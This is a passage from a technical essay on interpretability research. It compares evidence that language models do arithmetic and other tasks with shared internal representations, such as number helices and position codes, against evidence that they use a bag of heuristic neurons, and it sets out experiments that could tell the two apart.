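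| 60 or 68 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 2.28 |
| 63 or 65 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.31 |

Among two-digit answers, 54 and 74 are the closest alternatives to 64. 164 is at the same point as 64 on every circle, so only the linear part of the helix can distinguish them.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a true algorithm, but a sound method with a margin as small as 0.19 would also make mistakes in a noisy network. Still, the pattern of errors doesn't distinguish a helix from heuristics, because a bag of heuristics with reliable last-digit rules and vague range rules would also tend to be wrong by 10.

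### Why a shared code also predicts selective damage

In this simplified model, ablating the "ends in 4" neurons removes the period-10 contribution only for sums ending in 4. The ablation therefore impairs performance on exactly the prompts that fit the rule, although every neuron reads the same helix.

Accuracy would not collapse either. Periods 2 and 5 together still determine the last digit, and 64 leads 54 and 74 by 0.19 in the table's final column. With noise, some answers would fail because the lead over other rivals would be smaller. A partial loss like the 29 points in the removal experiment therefore doesn't require independent rules.

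The same reasoning applies to removal by prompt. A sum of 64 reaches the output through the neurons that respond to 64 on the various circles. Removing all of them destroys the answer, while removing neurons for other sums does it little harm. Nikankin and colleagues chose the matching rules using the correct answer, so any mechanism with late neurons that specialise in particular answers should show this effect.

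Selective damage rules out some mechanisms. In the constructed superposition network, every unit contributes equally to every answer, so removing a unit would not hurt one group of prompts more than another. The arithmetic neurons evidently don't work this way. But selective damage doesn't rule out a shared code for numbers, because a network can store a number in one shared code and still read it with specialised neurons.

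The helix experiments leave a gap of their own. They act on the stored numbers or on the stored sum, and don't show how the model gets from one to the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that it uses the identity

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

but could not isolate that step. A bag of rules could perform it, with the helix as its input and output.

The single-neuron evidence in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" has the same weakness. The paper models the input to each important GPT-J neuron as a combination of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. But a heuristic such as "the answer ends in 4" also repeats every ten numbers, so good periodic fits would be expected whether the model uses heuristics or a helix.

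The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Llama's neurons multiply two readings of the state together, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggested this might allow other methods. They said rotation could be one method in an ensemble.

### From layers to digits in Llama

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for steps in the computation by training linear probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes could decode the form of the expression, such as $a+b$ or $a+a$, by about layer 14, and carries and the sum by about layer 19. They decoded the individual digits of the sum with high accuracy only after about layer 28. When Yan applied the model's final step to the state at each layer, the right answer first became the top choice somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

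Yan takes this order as support for computation rather than memorisation. The order doesn't favour rotation over heuristics, since either could produce a readable sum halfway through the network. Yan did not run interventions to check whether the model uses this information.

Part of the order may come from the design of the probes. The probes for the sum chose among ten consecutive answers, such as 500 to 509, which share their first two digits, so they needed only the last digit. The later digit probes had to find digits across three-digit sums in general, which may be harder.

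In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depended on the digits in one place, such as the units digits 7 and 1 in 347 + 231. They then ran the model on that sum but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512. The model answered 573 instead of the correct 578, so only the last digit changed, to match the 3 in 773, the correct answer to the second sum. Over many additions, such replacements produced exactly the intended combination of digits in 51% of cases for the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

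These groups are far from sparse, as about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of them on average. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the neurons that depended most strongly on the digits and found familiar heuristics. A neuron for even answers was in the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Based on this small qualitative study, they suggested that heuristic neurons may be a manifestation of organised digit circuits.

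*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extended the heuristic account by comparing plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama models. In Llama-3-8B, many of the same neurons mattered in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons hurt performance, while keeping them and averaging out the other late neurons preserved most of it.

A shared code also predicts this overlap. If one neuron responds to the same sum in a word problem and in Python, earlier layers must have translated both into a similar form. However, the shared neurons often played different roles in different formats. Among the shared addition neurons, 54% had the same rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

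When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues also copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But those late neurons help produce the answer, so the copied activity may simply have supplied it. The correction would work whether the neurons implemented separate rules or all read the same code.

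### Twenty-eight neurons that write to circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects individual neurons to the circles. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 14 or 114, and it never produced a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the copied code is mostly circles whose periods divide 100.

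The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 make up about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%. Shilov and colleagues report that a different, gradient-based search later found 17 of the 28.

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes its output to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons with a given period add up as vectors, and their total points at or near the position of 22 on that circle. Each neuron therefore contributes part of a shared intermediate result, which later layers can use for numbers, hours or months.

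The same neurons still look like rules when examined individually. One multiplies two signals, the first active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Two others handle odd and even results. Removing only those two moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A researcher running an ablation study could record this as the loss of a parity heuristic, although in the shared code it is the loss of the period-2 circle.

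The researchers also trained probes to read the circles on ordinary sums, then altered those readings during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers changed to the intended targets, but only when the researchers made the altered signal ten times stronger than the original. Later layers may therefore use information outside these circles.

### What remains in dispute

For addition in Llama, the two accounts now look largely compatible. Researchers can sort neurons by recognisable rules, and the outputs of the neurons in layer 18 combine into a shared code for the sum. Removal experiments support the first finding, and experiments that change the code support the second.

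It is harder to say whether the step from two numbers to their sum should be called an algorithm. In layer 18, a few neurons per circle each cover some combinations of remainders, and their outputs add up to the correct angle. This resembles a small lookup table for each period as much as a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's trigonometric identity would be a simpler description, but none of these studies isolated it in a large language model.

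How language models perform other arithmetic operations is less settled. The helix did worse than PCA on the multiplication and division tasks, and some types of heuristic neurons don't match the helix's periods. For example, one subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B responds to answers divisible by 8.

The helix may also matter less in other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) reports 22 directions in Gemma4-12B that controlled its answers to sums and subtractions. The 11 directions that best matched periodic waves recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. This may be partly because Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time.

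Gemma nevertheless has a shared state for the answer. Juan and colleagues isolated 13 directions that barely affect the digit the model is about to write. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, they copied the activity in those directions from one problem to the other. The first digit stayed the same, and the next digit changed to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases.

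## Measuring every subset of a small group of components

Interactions that cancel in an averaged ablation curve remain visible in the full table of removals. Suppose a network has four components, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 when present and 0 when removed, and that its score is

$$\max(a, b) + c\,d$$

Either $a$ or $b$ is enough for the first point, and the second point needs both $c$ and $d$. Removing components in random order lowers the average score from 2 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Four independent components worth 0.5 each would give the same line. The full table of 16 versions distinguishes the two networks, because removing $a$ alone leaves the score at 2 and removing $c$ alone lowers it to 1, while removing any one of the independent components would lower it to 1.5.

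Yavuz measured every subset of groups of 12 neurons, which took 4,096 measurements per group. Each extra neuron doubles that number, so the 18 neurons in the demonstration that prompted the work would have needed 262,144.

That demonstration comes from Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, so researchers can study them directly. As Yavuz describes the example, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons related to the film makes it answer "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91. This comparison shows that the film-related neurons matter more than the random ones, but not how many of the 18 are needed for the effect, whether a different set would do the same, or whether the group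 matters for other questions.

### Twelve neurons that know nothing about the question

Yavuz first gave a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The 12 neurons came from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects when removed alone, and the other six ranked next on a gradient-based estimate.

Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of each subset with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and no pair of neurons departed noticeably from additivity. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

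Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values the same neurons took on other capital questions, and the margin stayed the same. Replacing them with their average over other questions did no harm either. The neurons' activity hardly varied between questions, typically deviating by 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal, so almost all of the damage came from the replacement value. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

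One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. A constant output cannot by itself favour A when A is right and B when B is right. The neuron therefore probably changes how strongly later layers respond to evidence from other components.

A rule about capitals and a component that stores part of a map both have to respond differently to different countries. These neurons did not do so on the questions tested, but someone who had only the removal results could have taken them for 12 small rules about capitals.

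The additivity is not surprising, because any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short distance, so the effects of small changes nearly add up. Even with all 12 neurons set to zero, the margin kept almost three quarters of its size. A larger disturbance could reveal interactions that this one did not.

### From Scar to Simba

For a second experiment, Yavuz wrote questions whose rival answer was a step in the reasoning. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Three models with one to two billion parameters answered nearly all the single steps correctly but only about half of the 20 two-step chains. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer.

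On chains that a model answered correctly, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values they had when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the intermediate answer then scores higher than the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
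| Chains that flipped with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains that flipped with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| $R^2$ of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

When the models wrote out an answer, it began with the intermediate name in 9, 9 and 8 chains.

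On the *Lion King* chain, the effect grew smoothly with the number of patched neurons in all three models. The table of subsets shows that the choice of neurons also mattered, although a smooth curve suggests that they contribute in much the same way. In Qwen3-1.7B, four well-chosen neurons were enough. Yavuz checked four such sets by having the model write an answer, and all four contained the same two neurons.

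Patching the same 12 neurons with their activity on a different two-step question also reduced the margin, by 85% to 92% depending on the model. Patching them with the matching first step reduced it by 152% to 189%, where anything above 100% means the answer flips. So roughly half of the effect came from disturbing the neurons, and only the rest depended on the right content. But the groups were specific to their chains. When Yavuz patched them on other chains, using each chain's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

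*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a related pattern for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable from them.

### Disjoint subsets and a small margin

Two sets of neurons with no member in common can each flip an answer without being copies of one mechanism, because simple addition can produce the same result. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched, and these effects add. If the margin is 5.5, any six neurons flip the answer, and so do the other six. If the margin is 7, flipping takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight chosen from 12 share at least four. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

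Yavuz's counts fit this explanation. Disjoint flipping subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, since the cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing one model's results, and low-margin chains may also differ in other ways.

But addition doesn't explain every case. If all the effects add and push the same way, disjoint flipping subsets are possible only when the whole group's effect exceeds twice the margin. On the seven chains that all three models answered, the group's median effect in Gemma-3-1B was 1.8 times the margin, so it exceeded twice the margin in at most three. Yet five of the seven had disjoint flipping subsets, so in at least two chains either the neurons' effects overlapped or some of the 12 neurons pushed the other way.

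The neurons' effects probably overlap, because subsets typically had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up the single-neuron effects. Even so, only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from additivity by more than the threshold, which was at least 5% of the group's effect. Testing pairs one by one can miss an interaction that all the neurons share. Each group has 66 pairs, so if the missing fifth were divided equally among them, each pair would account for less than half a per cent of the group's effect, far below the threshold.

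These studies are small, with at most 11 chains per model. Yavuz patched only the last position of the prompt, and numerical noise of up to 0.5 in the scores may hide weak interactions. The selection also favoured neurons that have an effect individually, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. A subset that looks unique among the 12 neurons may have equivalents elsewhere in the model.

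### Copies that add and copies that suffice

Whether the effects of removing components add up depends on how the next layer combines them. Suppose two components, A and B, each encode that an Othello move is legal, with the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. The table shows how much the output drops under three ways the next layer could combine A and B.

| The next layer | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
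|---|---|---|---|
| averages A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| takes the larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| multiplies them | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the next layer averages two copies of a component, the effects of ablating each copy add up exactly to the effect of ablating both, but they don't if either copy is enough on its own. Backup heads in GPT-2 small are closer to the second case.

Now suppose that A and B are two different rules. A detects a line that makes the move legal along a diagonal, and B detects one along a row. On a board with both lines, each has the value 1, and every number in the table stays the same. Additivity describes how the network combines contributions, not whether they are rules or copies. A near-perfect additive fit is equally compatible with a bag of heuristics and with a single board position that several components carry and a later layer adds up.

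Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these three kinds of combination in GPT-2 small, calling them ADDER, OR and AND gates. They patched the connections between components in two directions while the model completed sentences with the right name. Putting activity from an altered prompt into a normal run finds connections that are necessary for the answer. Putting normal activity into a run on the altered prompt finds connections that can change the answer by themselves. They classed a connection as AND if only the first method found it, OR if only the second did, and ADDER if both did.

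To check the classes, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. With AND gates, one removal did about as much damage as two. With OR gates, one removal did little damage. With ADDER gates, two removals did much more damage than one. The check is not fully independent of the sorting, since a connection was classified as OR partly because removing it alone seemed harmless.

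In this circuit, the OR gates, where either component suffices, almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates tended to join components with different functions. Chen and colleagues could tell which components were copies only because Wang and colleagues had already used other experiments to work out what the heads did.

The choice of measure also matters. Chen and colleagues used KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the scores. Removing two equal, additive contributions would therefore raise the divergence about four times as much as removing one. As a result, an ADDER gate can look like an interaction under KL divergence even when its effects on the margin simply add.

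Accuracy distorts the picture in another way, because it records only which answer scores higher. A different team, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured all eight combinations of three connections in GPT-2 on the name task:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

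Removing any single connection does little, but removing any two makes the model less accurate than a coin toss. Additive effects on the margin could explain this sudden fall if the margin were large enough to stay positive after one removal but not two. They would not easily explain why removing a third connection changes almost nothing, since a further loss of margin should make more answers wrong. The network must be combining at least some of these connections non-additively.

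### Pairs and triples in a model of cells

Small subset tables also exist for Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed 4,065 of its features one at a time and recorded 1,393,850 sizeable effects on features in later layers. This covered every active feature in one layer, but single removals don't measure interactions between features.

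To study those, Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, most of them related to a single biological process, and measured all seven combinations of removals in 200 cells. The features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11. If $d$ is the change in a later feature, measured relative to that feature's normal variation, the result for a triple is

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

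A value of 1 means that the effects are additive. The average was 0.59 for triples from a single process, and an earlier study by Kendiukhov had found a median of 0.74 for pairs. Removing all three features had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects for 94.1% of the affected later features, and a larger effect for 0.14%.

Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved. The two-component table is evidence against this. If either of two copies were enough, removing both would do more damage than the separate removals combined, and Kendiukhov found almost no cases of that. Removals that do less damage together than separately match the row in which the next layer multiplies its inputs, where the ratio for a pair is 0.5. They could also come from a chain. If the layer-0 feature works mainly by feeding the layer-5 feature, removing the second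 after the first does little extra damage, although neither can replace the other. Similarly, if one removal has already switched off a later feature, another removal can't reduce it any further.

Part of the shortfall may also come from the formula. Suppose three removals change a later feature by $+0.6$, $+0.4$ and $-0.2$, and their effects add exactly. The joint change is then 0.8, but the formula divides it by 1.2, the sum of the absolute changes, and gives 0.67. The ratio falls below 1 whenever exactly additive effects differ in sign, so it cannot by itself show how much the features interact.

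### Many explanations of one tiny network

Testing every subset of components can still leave the mechanism undetermined. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks of their XOR network that worked perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates that matched its activity. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found an average of 536 interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in all.

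Starting from the algorithm gave the same kind of result. Two candidate algorithms had a total of 159 perfect matches between their internal steps and groups of neurons, with some for each.

No trained network had only one reading. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. These figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped subnetworks that kept most of the parts.

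Tiny networks on an easy task may exaggerate the problem, since they have spare capacity. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the network. Deciding whether it uses a world model requires more, because the competing explanations describe different internal steps.

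*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports something similar in GPT-2, a trained language model. Chen and colleagues searched for subnetworks that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised overlap with the one they had already found. Two subnetworks, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, both reached 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes. Chen and colleagues argue that such subnetworks are both active in the intact model, which would distinguish them from backup heads. But a search over so many connections could also put together a subnetwork that the intact model hardly uses, and a test that only compares two names would not detect this.

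The choice of test did change how much the explanations agreed. With another search method, the two least similar subnetworks overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right name, and by 34% when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to connections that preserve the model's output in general and have little to do with the names.

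## Which further measurements separate the mechanisms

Even a complete table of removals can leave several mechanisms possible, so distinguishing them requires measuring something other than the performance lost when units are removed. The three constructed networks have the same ablation curve because their units' errors have the same variance, but the causes of those errors differ. A rule's errors come from the part of the input it uses, a superposition unit's errors come from the other features active at the time, and a copy's errors come from noise in its own supply. Each of the seven tests below changes one of these causes or measures its effects.

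### The direction that the output reads

It seems decisive to remove the answer itself instead of removing units, but this experiment settles nothing. Each constructed network's output depends only on a weighted sum of its 1,000 units. If $r$ is the list of weights and $a$ the list of activities, the total is $r\cdot a$. Deleting the direction $r$ from the activity gives

$$a' = a - \frac{r\cdot a}{r\cdot r}\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r\cdot a' = 0$$

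Removing this direction makes the total zero on every input. The error rate rises from 3 in 10 million to 50% in all three networks, although 999 of the 1,000 dimensions are intact. Keeping only this direction leaves every answer unchanged, so the direction is necessary and sufficient. This is true whether rules, a superposed model or copies produced the activity, because the result follows from the final sum.

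Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searches trained networks for small sets of directions, or subspaces, that are necessary and sufficient for performance. The method picks directions along which a layer's activity varies and to which the output is sensitive, then checks that the network still performs with only those directions and fails without them. On each constructed network it would return $r$, or something very close to it.

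In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Schiffman found a single direction in a late layer that controls whether the model prefers singular or plural verbs. The score was the chance that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so a model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5. Every model scored at least 0.91 when only this direction was kept and at most 0.25 when it was removed. Scores below 0.5 mean that the remaining activity favoured the wrong verb, perhaps because it matched the verb to the nearer noun in phrases like "The key next to the cabinets".

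This result is stronger than the one for the constructed networks, because the direction that the model's final step reads was not both necessary and sufficient in the same comparison. But the result doesn't show how a model works out that a subject is plural, which could take one rule per noun. Shilov and colleagues traced a related choice, between "there is" and "there are", to nine neurons in nine layers. As a group, those neurons also passed checks of necessity and sufficiency.

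Schiffman goes beyond locating directions, using three small transformers that learned to predict sequences that jump among four states with fixed probabilities. Each network stored the information needed for prediction in three dimensions. Schiffman fitted a linear map to how those three coordinates changed from step to step. The map's eigenvalues, which determine how it behaves when repeated, closely matched those of the true table of jump probabilities. This match does not show that the networks learned a world model. The states in the data already jump with those probabilities, so any encoding that gives each state its own point would produce the match, including one in a network with four separate rules, one per state.

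### Changing what else is active

In the superposition network, the error rate depends only on the ratio of units left to other active features. If the question stays the same but the input activates only 10 other features instead of 40, the error rate with 100 units left falls from 5.7% to 0.08%, the same as with 400 units and 40 features. The voting and copy networks stay at 5.7%, because neither the rules nor the copies use those features.

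The size of the improvement also measures how much of the noise is interference. A network with 20 interfering features and other noise of variance 20 has the same ablation curve, but cutting its active features to a quarter, from 20 to 5, lowers the variance from 40 to 25 and the error rate only to 2.3%.

A change of context may weaken the signal in a real network as well as add noise. Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination in TaxiGPT's prompt on long rides, leaving the taxi's position the same. The position signal weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect the network learned to weaken it when the goal is far away, and that interference is not the cause. The signal was also weaker at intersections whose directions overlap with those of many others. Measuring signal and noise separately, as they did, avoids mistaking one for the other.

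Simpler inputs can also be easier for rules. An Othello board with fewer discs has fewer active features but also fewer lines to check. The test works only if the features that change are irrelevant to the question.

### Sorting the damage by input

If a network consists of rules, removing one should hurt performance on inputs that a researcher can describe in advance. Suppose each rule in the voting network depends on four yes-or-no facts about the input. A decision tree with four questions, like those that Singh and colleagues fitted to Othello-GPT's neurons, could then predict a unit's vote perfectly. In the superposition network, a four-question tree could explain only about 2.4% of a unit's variance, because the answer accounts for 1/41 of it and each of the thousands of other features is rarely active and accounts for far less. The tree could also explain only about 2.4% in the copy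 network, where the rest of the variance is noise.

In arithmetic and in Othello-GPT, ablation damage followed nameable regions, but a neuron tuned to one region of a shared state produces the same pattern, as the helix for numbers showed. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the network's own board estimate, which they extracted with probes, and these did about as well as trees trained on the true board. We would expect this if the neurons read the internal board, but the estimate is right 99% of the time, so the two sets of trees would probably perform similarly anyway.

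Nikankin and colleagues found two further signs that arithmetic neurons do not simply contribute to the answer independently. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't raise the score of any answer. They write features that later layers can use, which helps to build an intermediate state. They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching rule neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. So the number of rules that apply to a problem doesn't explain the model's mistakes, although 100 problems is a small sample.

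Finding many local rules in a model may not show that it lacks a compact algorithm. In a discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the 2024 team's account of its work, a reader pointed out that a standard circuit for fast addition consists of simple Boolean operations with no visible algorithm. A chess or Othello program would also look like a mass of local checks if it ran them all at once. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

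By that standard, Othello-GPT's detectors of legal lines belong to one algorithm, because one sentence about trapping discs generates all 960 cases. The same account describes neurons that fire according to the move number, regardless of which moves the players made. The team thinks these neurons help because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game. The rules of Othello don't tie a square's legality to the move number, so these neurons are better candidates for true heuristics.

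### Reading unrelated features from one unit

Each unit in the superposition network carries a trace of every active feature. One test for this uses the sign of a single unit to guess whether an active feature unrelated to the answer has the value $+1$ or $-1$. The guess is right 56% of the time in the superposition network and 50% of the time in the voting and copy networks, whose units carry no information about that feature. With 1,600 inputs on which the feature is active, 56% is about five standard errors above chance.

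Researchers more often run this test on a whole layer, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they found that 4,516 intersections share 244 dimensions. A linear probe on the intersection directions also predicted latitude and longitude, explaining 98.8% of the variance for intersections left out of the fit. A probe on an untrained network of the same design still explained about 53% for one coordinate, so probe scores need that kind of baseline. Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the network uses these coordinates.

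A positive result shows how the network stores its features, and leaves open whether it computes with rules or with a model.

### Damaging the supply of some copies

The copy network's errors come from noise that enters each copy separately. If the variance of that noise rises from 40 to 200 in 500 of the 1,000 copies, an answer read from those 500 alone is wrong 5.7% of the time, while an answer read from the other 500 is still wrong 0.02% of the time. The whole network is wrong 0.19% of the time.

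The superposition network has no such separate supplies, because its noise comes from the other active features, each of which reaches every unit. Raising their number from 40 to 200 gives a 5.7% error rate in both halves. In the voting network, scrambling the part of the input that half of the rules use would damage only those rules. This test therefore separates copies from superposition, but separating copies from rules also requires the sorting test.

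TaxiGPT is a real example of a network in which the inputs to a redundant record have been identified. Its position estimate depended on its records of earlier positions. Erasing the moves themselves did not cause similar harm, so the network doesn't recompute its position from the list of moves.

Schiffman's study of the name task, in which a model must complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John", shows how this test can mislead. In the same six language models, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word was sufficient for the answer, and reversing the activity within it reversed the answer. Removing it did little harm, which looks like the effect of a spare copy elsewhere. Schiffman then extracted a second subspace at the earlier position where a name is repeated. Removing both brought performance close to chance, with scores of 0.53 to 0.69 on new sentences and names.

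The two subspaces are probably successive steps rather than duplicates. When Schiffman swapped the state at the repeated name, a linear map from that state predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the last word. If later layers can read the repeated name again, removing the result at the last word will do little damage even though the model computed it only once.

### Editing a shared state

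If a network computes a position once and uses it for many answers, one edit to that position should change every answer that depends on the edited part. Suppose the legality of ten Othello moves depends on the disc at D4. Changing that disc at the earlier stage of the superposition network would update all ten answers. The same edit would update all ten in the copy network if they all used its earlier stage.

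The voting network has no such place to edit. Its average lead for the right answer is 156 votes. Each reversed vote shrinks the lead by two, so changing one answer takes 79 reversed votes. With a separate set of rules for each move, changing all ten answers would take about 790 edits.

Schiffman's experiment on verbs comes close to this test. Schiffman searched for the direction using only four verbs ("is", "are", "was" and "were"), then reversed the activity along it while the models wrote freely. Other verbs changed number too. One Llama text began "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". This shows that the direction is more general than a preference for particular words. But it lies in a late layer, so it may represent "a plural verb comes next" rather than "the subject is plural". Checking pronouns, such as "they" versus "it", would help separate the two.

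The edit of TaxiGPT's position is more convincing because, to produce the correct move, the network had to combine the new position with a destination the researchers had not changed. The 93% success rate reported earlier came from the same 200 scenes that Beckmann and colleagues used to choose the strength of the edit. Over all 24,877 eligible scenes, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%, and for 94% of intersections it worked in more than half of the scenes. This larger evaluation still supports the view that the network uses a position code.

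A successful edit shows that the answers pass through a shared state, but local rules may still have built that state, as they seem to in Othello-GPT.

### Trying unfamiliar inputs

Error rates on unfamiliar inputs do not always separate the two mechanisms, even though rules that fit only the training examples should fail on new ones and a general model of the situation should carry over. If each rule in the voting network is right 53% of the time on unfamiliar inputs, down from 57.8%, the intact network's error rate rises from 3 in 10 million to 2.9%. The superposition network reaches the same 2.9% if the unfamiliar inputs activate 277 other features instead of 40. It still computes the correct position, but the next layer decodes it incorrectly more often.

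This misled researchers about TaxiGPT. It made most of its illegal turns on long drives with a distant goal, which accounted for 5.4% of the states in the test rides and 0.1% in ordinary rides.

The taxi result is a reason to be careful when interpreting the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues recount that, when two openings led to the same board, this network could predict a next move after one and reject it after the other. That is good evidence that the network behaves unreliably, but editing its internal representation of the board would test whether it lacks a usable board or has one and uses it incorrectly.

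Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into the input of the network version trained on random games, and measured how far its internal state travelled from one move to the next. These steps tended to be shorter after an illegal move than is usual at that point in a game. A score based on this difference picked out the illegal move from a random pair of one legal and one illegal move 68% of the time. It did better for moves that trapped no discs (76%) than for moves onto occupied squares (60%). The network's activity therefore reflects some violations, but a network that tracks the board and one that uses a set of rules about familiar games could both produce this result.

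### Checking for a planned route

A network can have a map without searching it for a route. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on many small mazes. In each new maze, it received a record of exploratory moves and then had to choose a move from a given place. Every maze used new random codes for its places, so the network couldn't rely on places it had memorised.

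In a five-by-five grid, the network often went straight to the reward after encountering it once in the record. It took a shortcut that wasn't in the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. As the record grew longer, the network's internal states for the squares came to match the grid's layout.

Fang and Rajan prevented the network, at the moment of choice, from attending to any record of a square between the start and the goal. It still chose correctly. A path search has to use those squares, so this is evidence against the network planning a path, even though this behaviour and this representation would suggest that it does. A separate gradient-based measure also gave weight to records near the start and the goal and little to those in between.

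The proposed explanation is that the network computes coordinates and moves toward the goal. If the start is at column 1, row 1 and the goal is at column 5, row 4, subtracting the coordinates gives the direction without any search. Probes could read the position and the angle to the goal by the second layer. Blocking the records near the start or the goal in that layer impaired the choice.

The network used a different method in branching mazes with 127 places. Only six places require a turn into a left or right branch, and these lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. Almost everywhere else the best move is back towards the entrance, and the network had a strong bias towards that move, which is a heuristic in the ordinary sense. For the six places, the records of earlier moves seemed to carry a mark showing that those places lay on the path, and the marking appeared to spread outwards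 from the reward from layer to layer.

So the network connected the steps of the route in its stored records, before the moment of choice. Blocking intermediate places only at that moment therefore can't rule out a route computed in advance. The experiment also has to block the exchange of information among the records.

### Retraining

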